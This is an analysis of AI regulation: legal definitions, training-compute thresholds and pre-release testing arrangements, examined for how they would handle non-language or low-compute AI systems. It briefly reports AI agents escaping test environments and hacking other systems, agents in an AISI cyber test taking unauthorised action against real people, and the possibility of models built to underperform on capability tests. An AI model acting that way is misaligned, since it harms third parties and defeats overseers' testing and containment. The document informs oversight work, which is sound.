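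The only phrase in the US definition likely to cause difficulty is "human-defined objectives", which comes from a definition adopted in 2019 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, and the EU's text now refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". An agent that learns by reinforcement may develop aims that nobody wrote down, and its developer could argue that these are not human-defined. The argument is weak, because a person still chose the reward used in training. The US definition would almost certainly cover the large non-language case, but it does not impose safety duties. Congress and the executive branch use it to define the scope of research programmes, standards work and government policy.

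On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that this did not change the reach of federal law, because the order defines the new term by referring to the old definition. More consequentially, the order gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new statutory definition and, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026), to consider whether it should replace the existing one.

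The deadline was 28 November, according to *The government stops saying AI* (2026) by Inside the Suits, a site that tracks public promises. No draft seems to have become public. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) described the order and its reception on 6 December but didn't mention a draft. Kratsios was to send the proposal to the President, so it could exist without being public.

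A new definition could easily cover an unfamiliar kind of AI less well than the present one does. Giella quotes Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, who predicted that Congress would use the new term, "Super Intelligence", only for a "frontier large language model" at or near superintelligence. Lieu was discussing vocabulary, not drafting a law, but a statute that used his phrase would exclude large models that are not language models, however capable they became. The term could instead come to mean AI above some level of ability, which would make architecture irrelevant but require officials to measure that ability.

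Wiley expects the proposal to affect laws on AI research, semiconductors and technical standards. It also warns that federal terms may come to differ from those in state laws and international standards. California's governor has already ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".

### How the definitions treat a large non-language agent

The table applies each definition to the large non-language case, assuming broad abilities and enough training compute to meet any threshold.

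| Definition | Deciding words | Does it cover the agent? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU "AI system" | "infers" | Yes | Duties depend mostly on how people use it |
| EU "general-purpose AI model" | "generality" | Yes, if the agent counts as a model and is on the market | Documentation, plus safety duties if it poses systemic risk |
| European Commission's output test | "generate language" | No, unless the Commission applies the exception | Guides companies and enforcement staff, but does not bind courts |
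| California, SB 53 | "data set" | Probably, if it learned from video; doubtful if it learned only from its own experience | Safety and transparency duties for frontier developers |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | "data set" | The same as in California | Similar duties |
| US federal "artificial intelligence" | "human-defined objectives" | Almost certainly | No safety duties by itself |

Reasoning models fit all of these definitions, because they still generate text and their developers still begin with a broad data set.

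### Research before release

A model that otherwise fits the EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model may still be outside the law while its developer is working on it. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) more broadly excludes research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. These exclusions let universities and companies experiment without filing paperwork for every prototype. They also mean that the law may not apply when a new kind of AI is least understood.

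The exemption has limits. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, even if the model is still in training. The Commission also treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as when the model is essential to a service the company provides to others. But the exemption's boundary remains unclear. Orrick noted in 2025 that the AI Office had promised to clarify companies' obligations during development, but that the guidelines contained no significant explanation.

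The uncertainty became a practical problem in 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought the research exemption meant the Act didn't cover such testing. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

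The lawyers' reading is plausible, since the exemption describes activities like a test inside a laboratory. The Commission could reply that the duties continue throughout a model's lifecycle. If an agent ran on a model already on sale, or on a later version of one, the guidelines would treat the work as part of the same lifecycle. The Commission could also cite the exception for real-world testing, but that argument is less certain. The Act describes such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape is neither planned nor part of that purpose.

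A new laboratory that sells nothing would have a stronger claim to the exemption than either company, because the Act could not cover its research as part of a marketed model's lifecycle. If the step from a first impressive version to superintelligence is as short as Byrnes expects, a dangerous system might never reach the market.

California's SB 53 goes somewhat further by requiring large frontier developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But a developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a well-funded start-up without sales would not have to send them.

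### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for frontier AI, none of which is law. According to a December 2026 comparison by the publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what would trigger a company's duties.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so its coverage, like the EU Act's, would depend on what counts as a model and what counts as a release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies, where they could see a system before it became a product. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability would work well for an unfamiliar architecture because a victim can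 point to the damage without explaining how the system works. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company covered by its definitions would have fewer fixed requirements to meet.

All three would regulate models. A company whose agent combines several narrower parts could raise the same objection as in Europe, unless the final texts define "model" as broadly as California does. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the new regulator revise the definition. The executive branch already works in roughly this way. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a June 2026 order leaves the government to set the standard for a "covered frontier model".

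### Law that needs no definition of AI

Some older laws apply to AI companies without mentioning AI. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Neither test depends on what a product generates or how it was trained.

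The demands that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sent to Anthropic and OpenAI could also go to a company selling a robot controller that processes no text. The FTC would not first have to prove that the controller was a general-purpose model. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

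This makes the FTC's power the most transferable legal tool discussed here, but it is limited. The Act does not require a company to test a model before release or to tell the government that the model exists. The FTC usually needs a complaint, a news report or a disclosure from the company to know where to look, and its staff would then have to understand the answers they received. The power would also be hard to use against a laboratory that has no customers and has made no public claims about safety.

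## Do training-compute thresholds work if dangerous AI needs far less compute?

A system that fits a legal definition may still escape the strictest duties if its training compute falls below a threshold. These thresholds are a reasonable way to identify the most capable models as long as capability depends mainly on training compute. Reasoning models have already made them less reliable, and they would miss dangerous models in most scenarios where such models need far less compute. The EU has the legal power to correct this, but officials could use it only after learning that a model below the threshold deserved attention.

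### The thresholds in force

| Threshold | Source | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines | A model that also passes the output test probably counts as general-purpose. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training content |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
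| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53, which New York's amended RAISE Act follows | A foundation model counts as a frontier model. In California its developer must publish information about it and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework |

The 10^25 threshold also determines who bears the burden of proof. A provider whose model is above it may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the European Commission expects the provider to supply the evidence, and the extra duties apply while officials consider it. If a model is below the threshold, the Commission has to show that it is among the most advanced. This difference matters more now that the Commission can fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

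### How companies estimate training compute

For most large language models, this formula gives a good estimate of training compute, C, in operations: C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

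One of the European Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the 10^23 threshold. Another of its examples has only 600 million parameters but is above the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

The formula suits only certain designs, but companies may instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. In another of the Commission's examples, an image generator used 200,000 chip-hours on chips running at half their top speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second, which comes to about 10^23 FLOP. This method would work just as well for a world model or a reinforcement learner on ordinary AI chips.

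The EU's AI Act counts "floating point operations", the kind of arithmetic most AI training now uses, so its threshold could miss training on hardware that uses another kind. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends the broader word "operations" for this reason. California's law already counts integer operations too.

Continual learning is a harder problem because training has no obvious end. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether regulators should count all the computation used to run such a model. If they did, a modest system with many users could pass a threshold meant for the most capable ones, but counting only the initial training would leave out much of what the system learned.

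### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, or roughly threefold.

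If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that first took 10^25 FLOP would take 10^25 / 3^t after *t* years, or 1.1 × 10^24 after two years and 1.2 × 10^23 after four. A few months later it would fall below the EU's lowest threshold. But Ho and colleagues' range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the four-year figure could be between about 10^22 and 9 × 10^23.

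These estimates describe models built before reasoning models appeared, so they don't measure the current rate. They may also make progress look smoother than it was. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual innovations from 2012 to 2023 and attributed most of the efficiency gain to the switch from an older architecture, the LSTM, to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, and small models improved much more slowly than the average suggests. If they are right, a threshold might stay useful for years and then lose much of its value when somebody finds a better architecture.

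The falling price of AI is a poor guide to this decay. A company can charge less for a given task because chips are cheaper or because it runs its models more efficiently, even if training took as much compute as before. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper hardware lets more developers afford the compute a capability requires, but doesn't change the amount required. They estimate that the compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million, which many companies could afford.

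Leading developers have meanwhile increased the compute used in their training runs four- to fivefold a year, at least until 2024. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported passing 10^25 FLOP, and they listed a few others that probably had. By April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass that threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold can therefore be too low to single out the most advanced models while still being too high to cover every model with the abilities that worried legislators in 2023.

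### A system that learns as efficiently as a person

The human brain gives a rough idea of how little compute a very different kind of AI might need. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, a computer performing 10^15 operations per second could more likely than not do what a brain does. One of his methods, which counts the operations needed to reproduce the signalling between neurons, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.

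At 10^15 operations per second, a person's first 30 years (about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds) would take about 10^24 operations. That is ten times the lowest EU threshold, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a hundredth of California's. Passing the lowest threshold would bring only documentation and copyright duties, and a learner that produced no text might not even count as general-purpose.

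Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10^22 FLOP is below all three thresholds. Spread over 30 years, it comes to about 2 × 10^13 operations per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain. At the top of that range, 30 years of computation would total about 10^26 FLOP, well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and close to California's. So whether the thresholds would work depends heavily on how much computation the brain performs, which neuroscientists cannot yet estimate precisely.

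Carlsmith estimated the compute needed to *run* something as capable as a brain. Multiplying that estimate by 30 years adds the assumption that a machine could learn as efficiently as a person. People start with whatever evolution has built into their brains, and a developer who didn't know how to reproduce that might need far more training compute.

Early versions would probably also waste compute, as the commenter on Byrnes's essay argued. If the first version needed 100 times the 10^24 estimate, it would use 10^26 and easily cross the systemic-risk threshold. Multiplying Byrnes's figure by 100 gives 2 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold.

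The mismatch would be even larger for the agent that Oak Lab hopes to build. It would use less than 10^21 operations a year, so it would take more than 10,000 years to reach the 10^25 threshold.

### Research that needs little compute

The experiments that produce a new method may be small. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, reported that its larger model took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train, less than a four-thousandth of today's lowest EU threshold.

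In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used to build two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated how many operations its inventors needed to develop it and how powerful their hardware was. He then asked which innovations would still have been possible under a cap on compute.

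About half of the innovations would have been possible even under very strict caps, such as limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Barnett concluded that caps alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But he also found that the compute needed for the more compute-intensive innovations was doubling every year, so a cap could still block some important work.

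His study covers only improvements to language models, and its count of innovations does not show how much each one mattered. It also examines caps that would forbid large experiments, whereas today's thresholds only attach duties to large models. Still, if strict caps would have left so much research possible, a reporting rule that starts at 10^25 FLOP is unlikely to reveal much of it.

### What counts as training for a reasoning model

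Caputo argues that reasoning models weaken compute thresholds even though they are still language models. The EU can in principle classify a model by its capabilities, but the AI Office cannot thoroughly test every general-purpose model, so he expected officials to rely on the 10^25 FLOP threshold and on knowing which few companies were in the lead. He also thought that more companies might become able to compete, which would make it harder to know which ones to watch.

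His claim that the EU seemed to count only pretraining compute has not held up. One of the Act's recitals also includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the guidelines that the European Commission published five months after his essay tell providers of the largest models to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

The guidelines do not name reinforcement learning, but they include any compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters, as reinforcement learning does. The compute for a model's attempts during training should count too. If a company privately generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants it to count the compute for all 100. California's law names reinforcement learning.

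Other exclusions leave larger gaps. A company does not have to count the training of a reward model, which scores another model's attempts. It also does not have to count the original training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a large one.

Suppose a parent model uses 200 billion parameters for each token and generates a trillion tokens of private training material. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so producing this material takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on it uses another 6 × 10^22. The small model's total is less than a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold, even if training the parent took 10^26 FLOP and the small model inherited some of its most dangerous skills.

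The EU's count also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions, so Caputo is right on that point. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, although they think it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

A company that adds reasoning to another company's openly available model may also avoid a provider's duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that observers estimated that training after pretraining uses 10 to 20% of a leading model's total training compute. That is below the one-third threshold at which a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. Even above the threshold, the company would have to document only its own changes, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

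Caputo suggests that regulators could also count computation used after a model's release. Cloud companies would report customers who used unusually large amounts of computation to run a model, unless the customer was trusted. He accepts that this would be more intrusive than watching for big training runs, because officials would have to learn what people were using the computation for. Such reporting would also do little about a system that is dangerous without much computation at any stage.

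For now the damage to compute thresholds is limited, because the leading reasoning models still start from very large pretraining runs and their developers are likely to cross the EU threshold anyway. The threshold is more likely to miss smaller models that other developers derive from them.

### The argument for a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of danger. Training compute tracks a model's prediction error, which tracks its capabilities, which track the risk, and each relationship is imperfect. They defend thresholds for the narrower purpose of deciding which models deserve a closer look. Companies can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure against records of chip use without seeing the model.

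On this view, crossing a threshold should mainly lead to notification, testing and risk assessment. The results would determine which safeguards a company needs. Heim and Koessler compare this to American environmental rules, under which officials carry out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. They also say that most AI rules, including those on discrimination, copyright and liability for harm, should not depend on compute.

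This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds include harmless models, because a company can show that its model is safe and drop the precautions. It is a much weaker answer to the problem of dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to carry out the more accurate second stage for them.

Their argument that compute is hard to evade is also conditional. They write that a developer cannot easily cut compute without losing capability "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", and the low-compute case does not meet that condition. They recognise that thresholds would become less useful if something replaced deep learning, but they expect any such change to be gradual. Transformers took several years to dominate AI, which gives this some support. There would be much less time if, as Byrnes estimates, only 0 to 30 person-years of further research were needed.

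One of their recommendations is already out of date. In 2024 they wanted regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because later stages usually used about 1% as much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the Commission's research centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in a model's parameters. According to the study, the link between pretraining compute and capability has also weakened.

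### Changing the number

The European Commission can change the EU's systemic-risk threshold without a new law. Under Article 51 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when technological developments make it necessary. A delegated act is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block, normally within three months. The Commission can change the 10^23 figure even more easily, because it appears only in the Commission's guidelines.

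The Commission has been slow to use the stronger power. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026 but gave lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

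It is not obvious whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which is a reason to lower it. But they also let more small developers reach that capability, and a lower threshold would regulate many of them. Heim and Koessler add that regulators may want to raise the threshold as they learn that existing models are less risky than they feared, or as society gets better at coping with them.

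Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. That would keep the number of companies manageable, but the threshold would probably have to rise as training runs grew, which would leave an AI that needed unusually little compute even further below it.

Lowering the threshold enough to include such a learner would also cover many harmless models. By July 2025 Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Commission's working paper had proposed 10^22 for its general-purpose test, as Orrick notes, and Byrnes's learner would have exceeded that. The Commission raised the figure after noticing that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities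 and non-profit groups. A new method may well first appear at such places, but few of their models would be dangerous.

Regulators could also switch to measuring "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as the extra compute that would have given the same improvement. For example, a model might have four times the effective compute of GPT-4 even if its training took fewer operations. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute yet, because researchers disagree about which performance score to base it on. The usual score is error in predicting text, which could not be measured for an agent that produces no text.

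### Designation and capability triggers

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The duties start as soon as the Commission informs the provider, which must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. Designation is the EU's best tool for dangerous models that need little compute, because the Commission can use it without changing the rules for other models.

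But a compact learner with few customers could score low on every criterion for designation except capabilities. The other criteria include the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the compute used and the number of users. The decision would therefore depend on tests, but officials would need a reason to run them, and the developer would have no compute-based duty to notify officials.

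Legislators could make duties start when a model shows a dangerous capability, such as being able to break into computer networks. In principle, this trigger would survive a change of architecture better than any other, because it applies however the model was built. Heim and Koessler see capability tests as a better guide to risk than compute but a poor first filter. The tests take a lot of work, nobody can run them before training begins, and a company might choose easy tests or design a model to do badly on them.

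Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring it under regulation. Regulators could reduce that incentive by making the tests compulsory, but they would then need another rule to decide who must run them.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would first choose which companies to regulate. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general AI. A covered company might then have to report regularly on new capabilities and how it tests for them, whichever models they appear in. Lawmakers would not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The rules could also cover risks outside any model, such as the theft of an important algorithm.

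This approach handles reasoning models well, and it would handle a shift inside one of the leading companies better than a compute threshold would. If one of them discovered a learner that needed only 10^22 FLOP, it would still spend billions of dollars a year on its other work, so it would still have to report. Alexander expects a change of method to come from these companies.

The spending threshold could miss new companies. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have each raised only slightly more than $1 billion, so either would have to spend nearly all of it within a year to be covered. The sample wording also refers to training on "extensive, diverse datasets", and as with California's "data set", it is unclear whether that covers the training of self-taught agents. Byrnes expects at most 30 person-years of further research before superintelligence, which would cost about $30 million even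 at a generous $1 million per researcher per year.

Lawmakers could lower the spending threshold, but they would soon be regulating many ordinary technology companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach could miss dangerous systems from companies outside the leading group, and say they have no very good answer. If such systems spread widely, they think strict controls on using and possessing powerful models might threaten personal liberty without working very well. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which does not require identifying the dangerous model first.

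## Would pre-release testing arrangements carry over to new systems and new companies?

Compute thresholds and legal definitions can at best identify a system that deserves attention, and someone then has to test it. Most of the contracts, secure facilities and expert judgement behind today's pre-release tests would still be useful for an unfamiliar kind of AI, but many of the tests themselves would not, because they work by exchanging text with a model. Testers' access to systems also depends largely on voluntary agreements with a few well-known companies, so a new company would probably not have one.

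### What an access arrangement contains

An access arrangement sets out who may test a model and on what legal basis, how long they have, what they may see, where they work and what they may publish. One of the most detailed public examples is in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to spend six weeks from early December 2026 examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

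Transluce's staff work at OpenAI's offices, on OpenAI's devices. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use. They can also read transcripts of earlier tests and the models' unedited chains of thought (their written intermediate steps). OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce writes the report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

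Almost all of these terms would suit an agent that controls a factory. The main exceptions are the chains of thought and the written transcripts, which such an agent would not produce.

### The main arrangements

| Arrangement | Legal basis | What testers get | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Voluntary agreements | Models before release | The institute publishes some results |
| US centre | Voluntary agreements | Models before and after release, often with weaker safeguards | The centre has published some joint reports with the UK institute |
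| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary framework | Up to 30 days with a model before "trusted partners" receive it | The benchmark is secret |
| European Commission | EU AI Act, backed by fines | Technical access, including source code | The Commission must protect trade secrets |
| METR at Anthropic | Agreement with the company | Access similar to an employee's | METR publishes, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
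| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreements with the company | Access within an agreed scope | The assessors publish, but OpenAI can request redactions and delays |

The UK institute (AISI) had begun testing models before release by February 2024. The US centre, part of the American standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often give the centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which makes it easier to find out what a model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and NIST describes them as flexible enough to respond quickly to advances in AI. That description would not exclude a new architecture, but the agreements' flexibility does not provide a way to test one.

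### The 2026 executive order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) created a separate process in June 2026 for models that are good at hacking. It told officials to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and officials choose together.

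The order mentions neither text nor training compute, so its definition could cover any architecture. But the definition is based on only one kind of danger. An agent might be able to run or wreck a chemical plant and still fail a hacking test because it cannot type a command. Thirty days is enough time to run an existing test, but probably not to develop a new one.

A new company would find the process hard to navigate. The law firm Ropes & Gray says developers may not know in advance whether their models meet secret criteria. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, says developers may also need staff with security clearances. Tech Policy Press suggests adding a public screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers can tell whether they face a review.

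Officials finished the detailed framework by its deadline in early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but had still not published it in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If the framework does stop them, the UK institute could lose early access to American models of every architecture.

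The order says it creates no licensing requirement, and Just Security notes that it cites no statute that would support one. Companies have still had strong reasons to cooperate. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which ended public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both argue that these steps amount to de facto licensing.

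Officials could put similar pressure on a company with a different kind of AI if they knew about it. But two such companies, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, are in Paris and London. Ropes & Gray warns that a foreign developer's government may have security concerns about the developer giving a model to an American intelligence agency.

### The European Commission's powers

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model without the company's consent when documents are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or when the Commission is investigating systemic risks. It can demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means", including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

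For an agent with no text interface, those technical means could include its simulator. The power would also apply to a company new to officials, so it would carry over more easily than the other five access arrangements. But the Commission could use it only if the agent counted as a general-purpose model and the research exemption did not apply. The Commission would then have to find experts who knew how to test the agent.

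### Evaluators inside companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies for weeks or months. In October 2026 Anthropic gave what it calls employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace. In November OpenAI announced narrower agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will spend four months examining models during training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

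The case for this kind of access extends beyond language models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late, because a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Both points would apply to a robot controller, and even more strongly to a system that keeps learning.

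Embedded evaluators could also ask engineers how an unfamiliar system works, but their access to it would depend on the contract. If OpenAI developed a new kind of agent, Transluce would have to ask for access, and OpenAI could refuse. METR has broader access at Anthropic, so its staff would be more likely to encounter such a project.

Outside testers might not be able to tell the public much about a new system. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state which findings depended on redacted material. A company with a secret new architecture would have more to protect, because the design itself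 could be its main advantage.

### Which parts depend on language

**Question sets** are the component most specific to language models. Testers often give a model hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically. Question sets are useless for testing an agent that cannot read, but they still work well for reasoning models, as long as testers replace questions that have become too easy.

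**Expert judgement** about biology or chemistry transfers much better. To write a good question about making a pathogen, a biologist has to know which steps are difficult, and could use the same knowledge to judge whether an agent operating a simulated laboratory had completed one of them. In October 2026 AISI published a study of protein models, which are specialised biological tools. It found that filtering their training data was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. These models are much narrower than a large non-language system would be, but the study suggests that the institute's biological expertise is useful beyond chatbots.

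Testers would lose **written reasoning** as a source of evidence if the new system did not produce any. It became important because of an earlier shift to reasoning models, which produced a record that evaluators could search for signs of deception. A non-language agent might also plan several steps ahead, but its plans would consist of numbers. LeCun's design could offer a partial substitute if researchers could turn its predictions into pictures, which might let testers see what the agent was about to do. They would first have to show that the pictures were accurate.

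**Test software** would carry over only in part. The UK institute describes its open-source program Inspect as a framework for evaluating large language models. Inspect helps testers write prompts, hold conversations, give a model software tools and have another model grade its answers. Most of that would not help in testing an agent that turns camera images into motor signals. The institute's sandboxes, closed computing environments where an agent can act without reaching outside systems, could hold almost any agent that runs as a program. Its statistical tools, which estimate how precise a score is and when to stop a test, need only repeated attempts and a way to score them.

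**Cyber ranges** are simulated computer networks that an attacker tries to break into. The score depends on how far the attacker gets, so the network and the scoring would both remain useful for testing other kinds of AI. But language models attack by typing commands. To test an agent that cannot type commands, testers would need an adapter that showed it a screen and converted its signals into keystrokes or mouse movements. A low score might then be due only to a poor adapter.

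**Secure facilities** would carry over with some changes. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its tests. To test an agent that controls machinery, AISI would also have to ensure that no output could reach real equipment.

Reasoning models have already tested several of these components. The UK and US institutes evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its full release and published a joint report in December 2024, so their agreements and many of their methods worked on the new models. But standard tests limit how much computation an agent may use, and AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit changed both the agents' measured ability and the field's apparent rate of progress. A test with a low limit could therefore keep producing believable scores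 while missing much of what a reasoning model could do.

### An unknown start-up brings an agent

Suppose a British company with 15 employees asks the UK institute to test an agent before release. The institute has never heard of the company. The agent learned in simulated factories and laboratories. It receives video and sensor readings and sends control signals. It cannot read or write text.

The institute could do a lot in the first week:

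- Its lawyers could adapt an existing confidentiality agreement.
- Its engineers could put a copy of the agent on isolated computers and check how well the company protects the original from theft. If the agent learns continually, they could save a fixed version to test.
- Its researchers could interview the developers about how they trained the agent, what they rewarded and what had gone wrong. They could also watch it attempt unfamiliar jobs in the company's own simulator.
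- Its chemists and biologists could list the most dangerous things somebody might do with the equipment the agent can operate.

By the end of the week the institute could tell ministers what the agent was for, which misuses seemed plausible and whether the company was taking basic precautions, but it could not say with much confidence how dangerous the agent was.

The institute would need simulated environments in which the agent could do serious harm, such as a chemical plant with safety systems it could switch off. The physics would have to be realistic enough for success in the simulation to be evidence of what the agent could do in a real plant. Using the company's simulator would save time, but the agent may have learned its quirks, and the company would have built the test for its own product. The institute would also need to compare the agent with, for instance, skilled operators and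 ordinary control software to know whether it added any danger.

The institute would also have to find a way to give the agent a harmful goal. A tester can ask a language model to try something. With an agent like LeCun's, testers might be able to give the planning procedure a new objective. An agent like Silver's, which learns from reward, might need more training before it pursued a different goal, and the institute would need the company's code and computers to train it. If the agent failed, testers would have to work out whether it lacked the ability or they had not trained it well enough.

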